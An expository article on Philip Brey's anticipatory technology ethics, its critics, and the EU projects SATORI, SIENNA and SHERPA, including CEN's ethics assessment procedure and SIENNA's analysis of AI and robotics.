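# Philip Brey's anticipatory technology ethics and the University of Twente's work in EU projects on AI ethics

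## Who is Philip Brey, and why assess a technology before it is in use?

Anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) is a method for finding and judging the moral problems of a technology while engineers are still developing it. The philosopher Philip Brey proposed it in 2012 in two overlapping papers, *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (in the journal NanoEthics) and *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (in Ethics and Information Technology). He later led research projects for the European Union. One product of that work, a procedure for building moral values into artificial intelligence (AI), is now part of the EU's ethical vetting of the research it funds.

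Brey is professor of philosophy and ethics of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. According to 4TU's profile *Philip Brey*, he leads a research programme called Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, in which seven universities take part. It runs for ten years and has a budget of €27 million. He is also a former president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology and of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology, which gave him its Weizenbaum Award in 2022.

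His earlier work dealt with computers already in use. In *Disclosive Computer Ethics* (2000), Brey complained that ethicists start from practices people already argue about, such as hacking or software theft, and treat the computer itself as a neutral tool. He thought some designs matter morally but go undebated because hardly anyone knows how they work. For example, a search engine looks harmless, but Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had argued that search algorithms often discriminate, so that not everyone has an equal chance of being heard on the Web. Brey wanted ethicists to examine a technology against a loosely defined value, such as privacy, and describe how the design undermines or supports it. Moral theory could come afterwards. A critical reply, *Disclosive computer ethics?*, objected that this simply moves attention to the issues Brey deems important. The objection has some force,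 since somebody has to pick the values before the analysis starts. Brey had tried to limit the problem by picking four that are almost universally accepted: justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy.

### Moor's call and the stages of a technology

The prompt for the 2012 papers came from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College and a founder of computer ethics. His essay *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* came out in 2005 and again in a 2009 collection. He expected genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology to bring further revolutions on top of the digital one. He thought none of this was inevitable, because societies choose which technologies to have and how to use them, and the real question was "How well will we choose?" Moor wanted ethicists to revise their assessments as a technology changes, work alongside scientists and engineers, and give more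 concrete guidance than general moral theories offer, but he did not supply a method for doing so.

Moor did supply a model of how technologies grow, which Brey sets out in the information technology paper. In the introduction stage, there are only a few expensive devices, mostly in laboratories, and people regard them as curiosities. In the permeation stage, devices become standardised, prices fall and the number of users rises. By the power stage, the technology is cheap and established, and it affects even people who never use it. Ethical problems increase through these stages because more people use more kinds of device for more purposes. Moor summarised this as "Moor's law", a pun on Moore's law about computer chips: as technological revolutions increase their social impact, ethical problems increase.

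Moor asked ethicists to project the consequences of a technology while it develops, although the law, taken alone, might suggest that they have little to do early on. Brey agrees with Moor, but thinks the model starts too late. He puts a research and development (R&D) stage before the introduction stage. No applications exist yet in the R&D stage. His example in 2012 was nanorobotics, where researchers were working on basic techniques for machines with parts near the scale of a nanometre, but nobody had built such a robot. Tissue engineering was then just leaving the R&D stage. Brey also separates research from development. Research may yield only principles and techniques, which leaves the ethicist with pure speculation, whereas development involves actual designs. He calls a technology emerging if it is in the R&D or introduction stage.

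During R&D, nobody knows which devices will result, who will use them or what for. Brey concedes in the NanoEthics paper that speculations about future technology are "often way off the mark", so an ethicist who builds on them may study the wrong problems. Ethicists could wait until more is known, but Brey wrote in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017) that it is very hard to make fundamental changes once companies have spent billions on developing a technology in a particular way and it has become entrenched in society. Scholars of technology often call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

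### Two ways to deal with an unknown future

An ethicist can avoid almost all guesswork by discussing only what follows from the technology itself, which Brey calls the generic approach. The developers of nuclear energy knew early on that any system they built would leave radioactive waste. Likewise, people knew before any product existed that genetic technology would involve modifying genetic material, which many found objectionable in itself.

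In the bolder forecasting approach, the ethicist predicts, or at least hypothesises, particular devices and uses, then examines the moral problems they would raise. Suppose nanotechnology yields particles that carry drugs to a precise spot in the body, and that both doctors and patients can easily get them. This would raise questions of privacy, confidentiality and informed consent that don't follow from the definition of nanotechnology as a set of techniques for manipulating atoms and molecules. Brey points ethicists to futures studies and technology assessment for their forecasts. Futures studies uses expert surveys, scenarios and statistical trends, while technology assessment covers the effects of new technologies on industry, the environment and society.

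Brey prefers forecasting because it lets ethicists discuss both the generic issues a technology raises and those tied to specific products, which may be more important. He suspects, for instance, that any problems with nuclear technology as such matter less than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. But he writes that forecasting is more valuable only "to the extent that forecasts can be reliable", and five years later he acknowledged that nobody had yet thoroughly tested current foresight methods.

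David Sanford Horner doubted that the condition holds. In response to Moor's call, he defended a "radical scepticism" about the claims of forecasters. He argued that imperfect information and sudden discontinuities limit what anyone can know about the future. He also pointed to the "Oedipus effect", in which a prediction alters the events it describes, and "revenge effects", in which a technology produces the reverse of what its makers intended.

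Someone who shares these doubts has another option besides studying only generic issues. Ibo van de Poel, whose proposal Brey discusses in the 2017 chapter, treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment. Since nobody can say in advance whether the technology is acceptable, Van de Poel asks whether it is acceptable to experiment with it, and lists thirteen conditions. For example, the experimenters must contain hazards as far as reasonably possible, inform the people involved and get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Society then introduces the technology in small steps and learns as it goes. Brey answers that this is an interesting alternative only if adequate foresight is impossible, though he allows that a combination may work best, with experiments used where foresight fails. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical and concerns how much anyone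 can know about a technology's future, and how far ahead.

### What Brey took from earlier methods, and what he found lacking

Four methods for assessing technologies at an early stage preceded Brey's, appearing between 2006 and 2010. The NanoEthics paper reviews three of them, and the paper in Ethics and Information Technology adds David Wright's ethical impact assessment. Brey evaluates the methods by three criteria: an ethicist using them should forecast without speculating, judge what is right instead of merely describing what people will think, and cover a broad range of issues.

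Palm and Hansson (2006), in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, proposed that ethicists work alongside developers throughout the life of a technology. The ethicist compares the technology's projected features with a checklist of nine issues, including privacy, sustainability, human reproduction and international relations. Brey agreed that checklists help and that engineers are best placed to explain a technology's basic techniques. He found the rest of their approach vague, because Palm and Hansson do not specify what the ethicist needs to learn from developers or how to use that knowledge in ethical analysis. He also thought the checklist was too short and said it lacked autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice, though the last objection seems hard to reconcile with his own remark that the list covers "gender, minorities and justice".

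He also objected that eTA looks only at the near future. Palm and Hansson chose that limit deliberately. According to *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* (Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey, 2015), they disowned any "crystal ball ambitions" and wanted a low-cost way to reflect on what developers already know. The short horizon is a defect only if one believes that ethicists should forecast.

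Wright, a consultant at Trilateral Research in London, wrote for people who run projects. *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (Wright, 2010) lists values and attaches questions to each, which the developer answers in consultation with the people the project affects. Under universal service, for example, the developer has to say whether all citizens will have access and whether people without computer skills will get training. Brey admired the long checklist and the detailed procedures for consulting stakeholders, but he objected that Wright never explains where knowledge of future products and uses comes from. The participants are apparently supposed to have it. Brey concluded that the method suits concrete design projects, in which the specifications and context of use are already known.

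Wright's examples support this. He opens with Buzz, a social network Google launched in February 2010 that automatically linked Gmail users to the people they emailed. A list of these contacts can expose a doctor, a lover or a whistle-blower, and Google had to change the service within days. His other cases are electronic tags for people with dementia, British electronic health records and airport body scanners. In each of them, the device and its purpose were already clear, and the question was whether to go ahead.

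Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding looked much further ahead. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), they argued that existing methods overlook how morality itself changes. Privacy may come to matter less in a society full of personal data, and people may think differently about responsibility once expert systems support their decisions. An assessor who applies today's morality to a technology of 2030 may therefore be using an outdated standard. To build a techno-ethical scenario, analysts first describe the technology and the current moral beliefs and rules around it. They then generate likely controversies from a catalogue of arguments used in past disputes over technology, and finally judge which resolution is most plausible. Their example follows medical experiments on human beings in Dutch society from 2010 to 2030.

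Brey praised the approach's detail and its attention to moral change, but objected that its users predict which issues people will argue about and how the arguments will end. He thought ethicists should instead say which issues deserve argument and how people ought to settle them. The objection recalls his older work on hidden moral problems. A serious issue may never reach the public because the technology is too opaque, and a loud controversy may rest on a misunderstanding. The criticism is sound but limited, because Boenink and her colleagues meant to help policymakers prepare for controversies, including misguided ones. Brey's preference also has a drawback, since the checklist he drew up for ATE consists of today's values, those "widely accepted in society and in ethics".

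ETICA, an EU-funded project, came closest to what Brey wanted, and he borrowed most from it. *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, by Stahl, Rainey and Goujon, explains how its researchers identified emerging information and communication technologies, then identified and evaluated the ethical issues they raised. For robots, the researchers considered applications such as household servants, companions and soldiers, and general issues such as the privacy risks of a machine with sensors. They then ranked the issues and drew up recommendations for policymakers. Brey kept this sequence of identification, evaluation and governance. He also refined ETICA's distinction between a technology's defining features, the resulting artifacts and their applications.

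Brey mainly doubted the forecasts. The ETICA team lacked the resources to do its own futures studies, so it extracted ethical issues from government, scientific and company texts and searched the academic literature for statistical links between technologies and ethical concepts. Brey observed that most of those texts were not based on futures research. The team assumed that the overall discussion of future technologies gives as reliable a picture of the future as anyone can get. Brey wanted somebody to check the predictions independently first, though he granted that the project had done some of this. He also found that much of the analysis returned to generic issues. For instance, the study of robotics examined only a few types of robot in detail.

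These disputes were among a small group of researchers who also worked together. 4TU's publication list for Brey names Wright as a co-author of reports from SATORI and SIENNA, the two EU projects that Brey led. It also names Wright and Bernd Stahl of ETICA as co-authors of a 2021 article on AI.

### The field twenty years after Moor

In 2025 Brey reviewed the two decades since Moor's essay and concluded that the ethics of technology had met Moor's challenge, going "from childhood to adolescence". He describes the field of the early 2000s as scattered over bioethics, computer ethics and other specialities. It had few methods of its own, dealt mostly with technologies already in wide use and had little contact with policymakers. He finds that most research now concerns emerging technologies, that methods have improved substantially and that the work has turned towards policy, partly because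 funders demand it. He reports only partial success in overcoming fragmentation, since most ethicists still specialise in one technology and many journals and conferences remain separate.

Brey helped to lead the movement he is judging, and the methods he cites as progress include ATE, versions of ethical impact assessment that he co-wrote, and his own work on ethics by design. As evidence, he describes new methods, funding programmes and regulations, but he gives no case in which an early assessment changed a product. His account also includes a small test of anticipation, Moor's announcement of three new revolutions. Brey calls Moor's assessment largely correct but adds that two of the three, nanotechnology and neurotechnology, have been less transformative than people expected. Much of the upheaval came instead from the digital revolution already under way in 2005, through social media,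 smartphones and AI.

Hansson, who had helped to start the field with eTA, wrote in *Ethics and technology assessment* (2024) that a focus on unrealistic scenarios with little practical relevance has often impeded the ethical analysis of emerging technologies. He advised ethicists to learn from technology assessment, which focuses on reasonably plausible developments.

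## How does anticipatory technology ethics work, and do its forecasts hold up?

An ethicist using ATE describes a technology and its likely products, checks the description against a list of values, and judges how much any conflicts matter. Brey's method repeats these steps at three levels, because a technique, a machine built with it and a particular use of that machine raise different questions.

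The technology level covers the techniques themselves. Brey counts techniques as one technology if they serve the same purpose, belong to the same field, or resemble each other in form or function. Nuclear technology, for instance, consists of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers the things and procedures people develop with those techniques, such as reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and the irradiation of food. The application level covers particular ways of using or configuring an artifact. If the same service robot does household chores in one place and assists disabled people in another, Brey counts two applications of one artifact.

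The ethicist looks for different kinds of issue at each level:

| Level | Kind of issue | Brey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Inherent in the technique | Genetic engineering manipulates DNA |
| Technology | Consequence of most products or uses | Nuclear energy produces waste |
| Technology | Specific risk of developing it | Nanorobots that copy themselves unstoppably ("grey goo") |
| Artifact | Inherent in the thing | A video game that degrades human beings |
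| Artifact | Consequence of most uses | Petrol cars emit greenhouse gases |
| Artifact | Specific risk of using it | Companies track people through their smartphones |
| Application | Morality of the intended use | In vitro fertilisation for older women |
| Application | Unintended harm to users | Violent games make some players more aggressive |
| Application | Unintended harm to others | A factory's toxic emissions harm its neighbours |

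### Who supplies the forecast

For the technology level, Brey thinks ethicists will probably need to consult only engineers, who know the techniques and can say which ones may come next. Products and uses depend on much besides engineering, so he wants futures research for those two levels. Ethicists begin with published forecasts and technology assessments. They then survey experts or bring them together for discussion. The experts should include historians, sociologists and marketing specialists as well as engineers and forecasters, and they also judge whether the published forecasts are plausible. Company studies and even science fiction may supply ideas, provided somebody checks that the ideas are feasible. If all this yields too little, ethicists carry out their own futures studies.

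Ideally, ethicists end up with what Brey calls "a systematic timed prediction" of artifacts and applications in each domain, from healthcare to defence. He accepts that many studies will have to settle for less because time and money are short. He also expects ethicists to add forecasts about matters that general futures research may neglect, such as how people might abuse deep brain implants designed for psychiatric treatment.

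### From forecast to judgement

In the identification stage, the ethicist compares the forecast with moral values. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this, so Brey asks for an operationalisation, a description of the real-world conditions under which the value is realised or frustrated. He describes information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself, so it is realised when people can control that access. The ethicist can then ask whether a forecast information system is likely to give people this control, or whether there is a significant probability that it won't.

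Brey's checklist groups values under four headings. "Harms and risks" ranges from bodily injury to environmental and social damage. "Rights" includes freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property and animal welfare. "Justice" covers discrimination and the distribution of goods and hazards, including between generations and between richer and poorer parts of the world. "Well-being and the common good" includes happiness, friendship, democracy and culture.

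Brey concedes that any checklist of ethical issues is necessarily incomplete. For instance, some writers propose that advanced robots should have rights, an issue most checklists would miss. He therefore tells ethicists to also search the literature and to derive issues from stakeholders' values or the ethicists' own moral intuitions. This is sensible, but two competent teams could still identify different issues.

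In the evaluation stage, the ethicist considers how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society and how it conflicts with other values. Brey offers no scale or procedure for weighing these factors. Three optional stages follow, in which the ethicist helps developers change the product (design feedback), says who should deal with which problem (responsibility assignment) and says what policymakers should do (governance).

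### Ambient intelligence, worked through

Brey's main example is ambient intelligence, surroundings with embedded sensors and networked computers that respond to the people in them. At the technology level, he uses a 2001 analysis by Marc Langheinrich, who identified four features that affect privacy: the systems are everywhere, are largely invisible, sense what people do and say, and amplify memory. Because the devices are unobtrusive, people often won't know that one is collecting their data.

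The artifact level requires forecasts. Forecasters can start from a technology, such as cameras combined with advanced AI, and ask what it would make possible. They can also start from a domain such as the home, or from a human need such as nutrition. Discussions of the future home already included interactive bathroom mirrors, fridges that take stock and buy food, and stereos that choose music to suit the mood. Brey observes that a device's ability to recognise emotions or infer desires raises a privacy issue however its owner uses it.

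At the application level, Brey imagines a device that asks its users to consent to the decisions it makes. Young children and mentally incompetent adults cannot give informed consent, so the device raises a problem in their homes that it doesn't raise elsewhere.

The ethicist then evaluates how serious the loss of privacy would be and how privacy conflicts with autonomy, security and well-being. The design feedback is to limit the personal data that devices store and transmit, encrypt what remains, and process personal information only with informed consent. Brey would also make designers responsible for safeguarding privacy, users for being aware of the threats, and policymakers for regulating design and use.

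The example explains the procedure well but does little to show that forecasting is worth the effort. The advice about storage and encryption follows from the general features of ambient intelligence, so an ethicist could have given it without knowing about smart fridges. Brey also recommends informed consent just after pointing out that some users cannot give it, and he doesn't say who should decide for them.

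### Does speculation crowd out real problems?

The best-known objection to this kind of work predates ATE. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement through nanotechnology for engaging in "speculative ethics". According to the blog post *Against nanoethics*, he thought such writers slid from "if" to "then". They begin with a condition, such as "if molecular nanotechnology is possible", then move on to consequences that seem to demand attention now and lose sight of the condition. Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, quotes a later version of the objection by Nordmann and Arie Rip, who complained that ethicists were discussing devices that read our thoughts while neglecting incremental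 changes of greater moral significance.

Brey shares part of this worry. In the NanoEthics paper, he warns against ethicists who "lose themselves in idle speculation", and ATE includes expert checks to prevent this. Even so, he includes grey goo in his examples of issues an ethicist might identify. He doesn't endorse the scenario, but an ethicist following ATE could carry it into the evaluation stage, where only a judgement of its likelihood would lower its priority.

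One can also defend attention to remote possibilities on the ground that some of them would be terrible. In *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, which sets out the SIENNA project's general method, Brey, King and colleagues (2021) argue that an issue almost certain to arise but affecting only one person matters much less than one with a small chance of affecting the entire human race. This is a good reason not to ignore every unlikely future, but it doesn't excuse a writer who forgets that the future under discussion is unlikely.

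Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defended speculation on the grounds that it can bring out values that would otherwise go unheeded, open up new ways to frame an issue, and let people ask questions that might go unvoiced. Speculation could do all of this even if every scenario turned out to be wrong, so her argument supports it as an exercise for the imagination. It does not show that forecasting can pick out issues that will actually arise, which is how Brey justified it.

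### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

The unsigned blog post *What is anticipatory ethics about?* objects that neither Brey nor later reviewers evaluate how well any forecasting method performs. It adds that when a technology's consequences are unknown, an ethicist using ATE has to predict them and then predict their effects, so errors in the first forecast carry into the second.

The complaint about missing evidence fits the main review of the field, Floridi and Strait's *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (2020). It compared six groups of methods, including ATE, and discussed their cost, breadth and practicality, but reported no success rates. Floridi and Strait wrote that successful methods tend to predict small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in institutions or abstract principles, because local changes involve fewer unknowns. This is plausible, but they gave no figures for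 it either.

The blog's author goes further and asserts that the forecasts are no better than chance. The post contains no data for this, and chance is hard to define when the possible answers form an open-ended list. The accuracy of ATE's forecasts is therefore unknown, which is still a problem for ATE because its advantage over the generic approach depends on that accuracy.

Brey's ideal forecast includes dates, so a researcher could test the method by listing the predicted products, uses and harms, waiting, and counting the hits, misses and false alarms. The scoring would have to allow for Horner's Oedipus effect, since a forecast looks mistaken if its warning leads developers to prevent the harm. The researcher would also have to count the serious problems that nobody predicted.

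SIENNA tested its method on AI and robotics, human enhancement and human genomics. Brey and colleagues describe these studies as "extensive testing and calibration", and they changed the method as a result. But their account concerns how to carry out an analysis, such as the difficulty of dividing a technology into levels. They chose a twenty-year horizon, so nobody can yet fully check their forecasts.

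### Would a company use it?

Floridi and Strait were interested in technology companies, and a Facebook grant supported their work. They briefly criticize ATE itself for taking a lot of time, lacking a clear account of how to find the material for an analysis, and using a checklist that may vary with the moral framework of whoever draws it up.

They raise broader problems with using ethical foresight inside firms. Most methods include no guidance on who in a company should carry out the analysis or how a large organisation should scale it up. A firm that sells worldwide also has to choose an ethical framework, although communities differ in how much they value privacy or autonomy. The methods also consider a technology separately from the company that makes it. Facebook's dating service, for example, raised questions about the use of data across Facebook's other products that a small company's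 dating service would not have raised.

Companies' incentives may be the hardest problem, because interviews and focus groups take time and can expose trade secrets, while releasing products early is profitable. Floridi and Strait doubt that any effective process can fully overcome this problem. They suggest supplementing interviews with simulations in which AI agents play malicious users and attack a test version of the product. These simulations could find particular weaknesses faster, but they require a test version, so they come later in development than the stage for which Brey designed ATE.

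Floridi and Strait also report what Katie Shilton observed when she studied how designers practise anticipatory ethics. Teams working on infrastructure, which ordinary users never see, struggled to imagine its social context and could easily say that a problem was someone else's to solve. Design teams also usually needed a finished prototype before they could start evaluating, and by then they had already built some values into the technology. If that is typical, engineers may be least able to do the analysis early in the design process, when it would be most useful.

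### SIENNA's seven steps

SIENNA's version of ATE gives much more instruction. Brey and colleagues combined it with the ethical impact assessment from the earlier SATORI project and arrived at seven steps:

1. Specify the subject, aim and scope, including how far ahead to look.
2. Divide the subject into the technology, product and application levels.
3. Describe each level, including likely developments.
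4. Identify the potential impacts and the people they would affect.
5. Identify the ethical issues.
6. Analyse the issues and the conflicts between them.
7. Evaluate them and make recommendations, if the purpose of the study calls for it.

More than half of the work now comes before the ethical analysis. Step 4 may include a full social and economic impact assessment, and Brey and colleagues name foresight techniques, such as technology roadmaps, for the first five steps. They also warn academics against searching only peer-reviewed journals. Most emerging technologies come from companies, they write, so researchers should also read trade magazines, patent applications and investors' material.

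Evaluation was a core stage in 2012 but has become optional. Brey and colleagues illustrate the change with security cameras that recognise faces. An analyst who stops at step 6 explains how the cameras threaten privacy and how protecting privacy might reduce security. Continuing to step 7 requires a recommendation, perhaps that the police may use the cameras only with a database of wanted criminals and with safeguards against other uses of the data. Stopping at step 6 suits a study that others will use to make their own decisions. It also allows ethicists to avoid the normative judgement that Brey had found missing in techno-ethical scenarios.

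In 2012 Brey hoped for predictions that included timing, but the SIENNA report treats it as an axiom that the future is unpredictable and says that foresight studies deal with what might happen. The report still uses probability to set priorities. When a small project finds more issues than it can handle, it says, researchers should cross-reference each issue's estimated probability with its ethical importance.

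### TechEthos and plausible futures

TechEthos, another EU-funded project, applied ATE to climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality (virtual and augmented worlds) between 2021 and 2023. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) describe the difficulties they met and revise the method in response. Brey commented on a draft.

Umbrello and colleagues found the boundaries between the levels too vague to apply consistently to such different technologies. Brey and colleagues had a similar problem with CRISPR gene editing, which is a basic technique for geneticists and a finished product for the people who use it in medicine. Umbrello and colleagues start at a higher level, with families of technologies that share a goal, and work down through technologies and techniques to individual use cases. For example, climate engineering is a family,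 carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air at a particular industrial site is a use case.

They also objected that ATE relies on experts and concentrates on harm. The checklist mentions happiness and democracy, but in the identification stage Brey asks whether a technology will damage such values. Umbrello and colleagues want analysts to record desirable effects too, because judging whether a technology distributes its benefits and burdens fairly requires looking at both. Analysts would also involve the public and study the stories people use to make sense of new technology, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer". The process ends with questions for designers. For an extended reality system, these would include whether it takes account of changes in its users' behaviour and who profits from those changes.

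Their most consequential change is to replace likely futures with plausible ones. They ask who considers a future likely, on what evidence and with what motives. Instead of a single forecast, they write contrasting scenarios, each of which must be socially, technically, economically and politically coherent. This is useful because an expert's estimate can conceal a commercial interest, and people sometimes present a technology as inevitable to hurry a decision. Readers of several scenarios may also find it easier to see that society still has choices.

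However, a coherent scenario can still have almost no chance of coming true. Suppose a harm would affect ten million people. If its probability is one in a hundred, the expected number of victims is 100,000, and it deserves a lot of attention. If its probability is one in a hundred million, the expected number is 0.1, less than for a harm certain to befall one person. An analyst who knows only that both futures are plausible cannot tell these cases apart. Dropping likelihood also removes the best answer to Nordmann, because nothing then stops a vivid but improbable scenario from taking time that a present problem needs. It makes the method harder to test as well, since a claim that something was plausible is much harder to refute than a prediction.

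The worries about experts don't require such a drastic remedy. Analysts could give rough probabilities, say who supplied them and why, and invite others to dispute them, while using scenarios to widen the range of futures they consider. Umbrello and colleagues call for empirical evaluation of their version as a next step. They don't compare the two versions on the same technology, so it is unclear whether the new one helps analysts find important issues they would miss with the old one.

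### Matching the method to the technology

De Jong approaches the uncertainty differently in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), by asking how detailed an ethical analysis a technology is ready for at a given time. This "ethics readiness" is separate from whether the technology is morally acceptable. De Jong builds on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers use to describe maturity, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system that works in its real environment. De Jong considers ethical reflection relevant from the outset, but detailed analysis of outcomes appropriate only as the technology matures and the uncertainty shrinks.

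De Jong tests the idea on quantum technologies, which ethicists often discuss as a single technology. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* places quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3, with no scalable prototypes. The ethics of these technologies is also at an early stage, and *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) draws on the nanoethics debate to guide it.

If de Jong's argument were applied to ATE, ethicists would concentrate on the technology level while a technology is young and add the artifact and application levels as prototypes appear. This would answer much of Nordmann's criticism and save effort on forecasts that nobody can yet make well. But it would partly give up one of Brey's aims for forecasting, which was to find the problems of particular products while developers could still change them cheaply. Prototypes may come too late, since the design teams Shilton studied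 had already fixed some of their values by the time they had one to examine.

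## What did the SATORI, SIENNA and SHERPA projects produce?

Brey's group applied its ideas about early assessment in three EU-funded projects. SATORI sought a common European way to assess the ethics of research and innovation in any field. It ran from January 2014 to September 2017 with 17 partners from 13 countries, according to *Periodic Report Summary 3* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Twente coordinated SATORI and then SIENNA, which studied human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics from October 2017 to March 2021. SIENNA had 13 member organisations and a budget of €4.0 million, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*.

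SHERPA (2018–2021) dealt with "smart information systems", its name for systems that combine AI with big data analytics. De Montfort University in Leicester coordinated the project under Bernd Stahl, and Twente was one of the 11 partners listed on CORDIS. Twente worked mainly on guidelines for developers and users. Late in the project, it also led the report *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021), which describes how to build ethics into AI systems.

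The projects shared many people. Trilateral Research, David Wright's firm, was SIENNA's deputy coordinator (University of Twente, *People prefer robots that look different from them*, 2020). De Montfort was both a partner in SATORI and its "independent evaluator". So when one of these projects adopts another's results, that is weak evidence that outsiders find them useful.

### SATORI's ethical impact assessment

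SATORI's researchers compared how universities, companies, funders and governments assessed ethics. They wrote 47 reports and found that approaches varied widely and that the people using them communicated little with each other. They then drafted a common framework, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published in June 2017 as a two-part document, CWA 17145. Part 1 covers ethics committees. Part 2, CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), sets out a procedure for ethical impact assessment (EIA).

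The project called this CEN workshop agreement the world's first pre-standard for ethics assessment. Such agreements need only the approval of the interested parties who take part, so it has less authority than that description may suggest. CEN states on the first page that nobody should regard it as an official standard. Brey, two of his Twente colleagues and Wright helped develop it.

ATE starts from a whole technology, whereas this procedure starts from a single research project. While the team is still writing its proposal, someone in the organisation answers nine screening questions to determine whether the project needs an assessment. If the answers raise concerns, the team plans an assessment, identifies the likely ethical impacts, evaluates them, takes remedial action and submits the work to an outside review. If they don't, an independent body still checks the screening.

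Each screening question gets a score from 1 to 5. The number of issues and their scores then determine the size of the assessment:

- **Small:** one or two issues, at least one scored 2. A part-time assistant does it, mostly at a desk.
- **Medium:** three or four issues, at least one scored 3 or 4. A full-time researcher leads it and consults stakeholders.
- **Large:** five or more issues, at least one scored 4 or 5. A professor or outside consultant leads it full-time.

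CEN recommends spending 1 to 10% of a project's budget on the assessment, and never more than 20%. For a project of SIENNA's size, 1 to 10% would be roughly €40,000 to €400,000.

Larger assessments also use more foresight methods. A small one can rely on reading about trends and consulting experts and stakeholders, while a large one adds a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. CEN advises teams to put relatively more effort into foresight when a technology is immature, as measured by technology readiness levels. De Jong later used the same scale to argue almost the opposite, that detailed analysis of outcomes should wait until a technology matures.

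### Trying the procedure on nanomaterials

Malsch, Isigonis and colleagues (2023), in *Testing ethical impact assessment for nano risk governance*, turned the procedure into online tools and tried them on six cases, including water treatment, solar energy and tyres. In their version, the score measures severity only. At a training event in November 2021, three groups of participants scored the use of nanomaterials in dentistry, with 0 meaning that they saw no issue:

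| Type of impact | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Health | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sustainability | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Common good | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Equality | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Liberties | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three groups concluded that the case needed a medium assessment, although the ethicist on the project had thought a small one sufficient. The groups disagreed about why. Group 1 saw a problem with equality but not with sustainability, while group 2 saw the reverse. Scores also differed for nanomaterials for cleaning wastewater in developing countries, where nanosafety experts gave 3 to 4 and the ethicist 1 to 2. That session lasted only half an hour, so Malsch and colleagues couldn't tell whether people disagreed about the ethics or read the scale differently. Either way, the size of an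 assessment seems to depend a good deal on who does the screening.

The sizing rule also has gaps. Group 3 found six issues with a top score of 3, which under CEN's wording is too many issues for a medium assessment and too low a score for a large one. The online tool resolves this by making the assessment medium. More worryingly, a project with a single issue scored 5 fits none of CEN's three sizes. CEN also lets one number stand for likelihood, severity or both, so an unlikely catastrophe could reasonably get a 1 or a 5. SIENNA's later method avoids this by having researchers estimate probability and ethical importance separately.

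The wastewater case shows what the later steps can add. Some of the communities had no clean water, so delay would harm them, but the nanomaterials might leak into the water, with uncertain effects. Malsch and colleagues recommended that the developers investigate the leakage properly and meanwhile work with the government or donors to supply clean water from other sources. This sensible advice came from considering a conflict between two values, the human right to water and precaution.

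However, Malsch and colleagues skipped the foresight study because they thought the existing literature supplied enough issues. They also counted the peer review of their article as the external review. So the test supports the procedure as a way of organising ethical questions about a known application, but it doesn't show whether SATORI's anticipatory methods work.

### SIENNA's analysis of AI and robotics

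SIENNA returned to analysing whole technologies. In *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies* (August 2019), Jansen, Brey and colleagues applied an early version of the project's method to AI and robots. They began with general issues, then went through 17 kinds of product, from computer vision to swarm robots, and 23 areas of application, from farming to defence. They also considered particular groups, such as children and the elderly. SIENNA looked twenty years ahead, but this analysis concentrated on the next five to ten.

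Their discussion of algorithms illustrates the general level. An algorithm that adds two numbers is morally neutral, but the designers of many other algorithms have to take a moral position. Jansen and colleagues borrow a case from Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson, in which software turns a heart scan into an image and needs a threshold for showing tissue as light or dark grey. Depending on the threshold, more healthy people undergo unnecessary tests or more disease goes unnoticed. The programmer therefore makes a moral choice even though the software only produces a picture. Brey had asked ethicists in 2000 to look for hidden choices of this kind.

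The team mostly collected issues from existing literature and from experts. Where it found little literature, it did its own analysis. For example, it pointed out that a diagnostic system could fail minority patients if its knowledge base left out how symptoms differ between groups.

Jansen and colleagues deliberately made no moral judgements or recommendations, leaving these to later reports. This makes their analysis useful as a catalogue, but a policymaker who reads its roughly 200 pages won't learn which problems to tackle first.

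### Three projections, seven years later

Most of the analysis makes claims about what AI "may" do, which are hard to prove wrong, but a few passages are definite enough to compare with what has happened since.

Jansen and colleagues reported that many experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was unlikely within twenty years, and they gave AGI and superintelligence about half a page. They cited their own interviews with five AI experts and a larger survey, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Since SIENNA's horizon ended in 2039, the survey gave little support for setting the subject aside. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at roughly 50%. Legg may be wrong, but after the rapid progress of language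 models since 2019, twenty years no longer looks like a cautious estimate.

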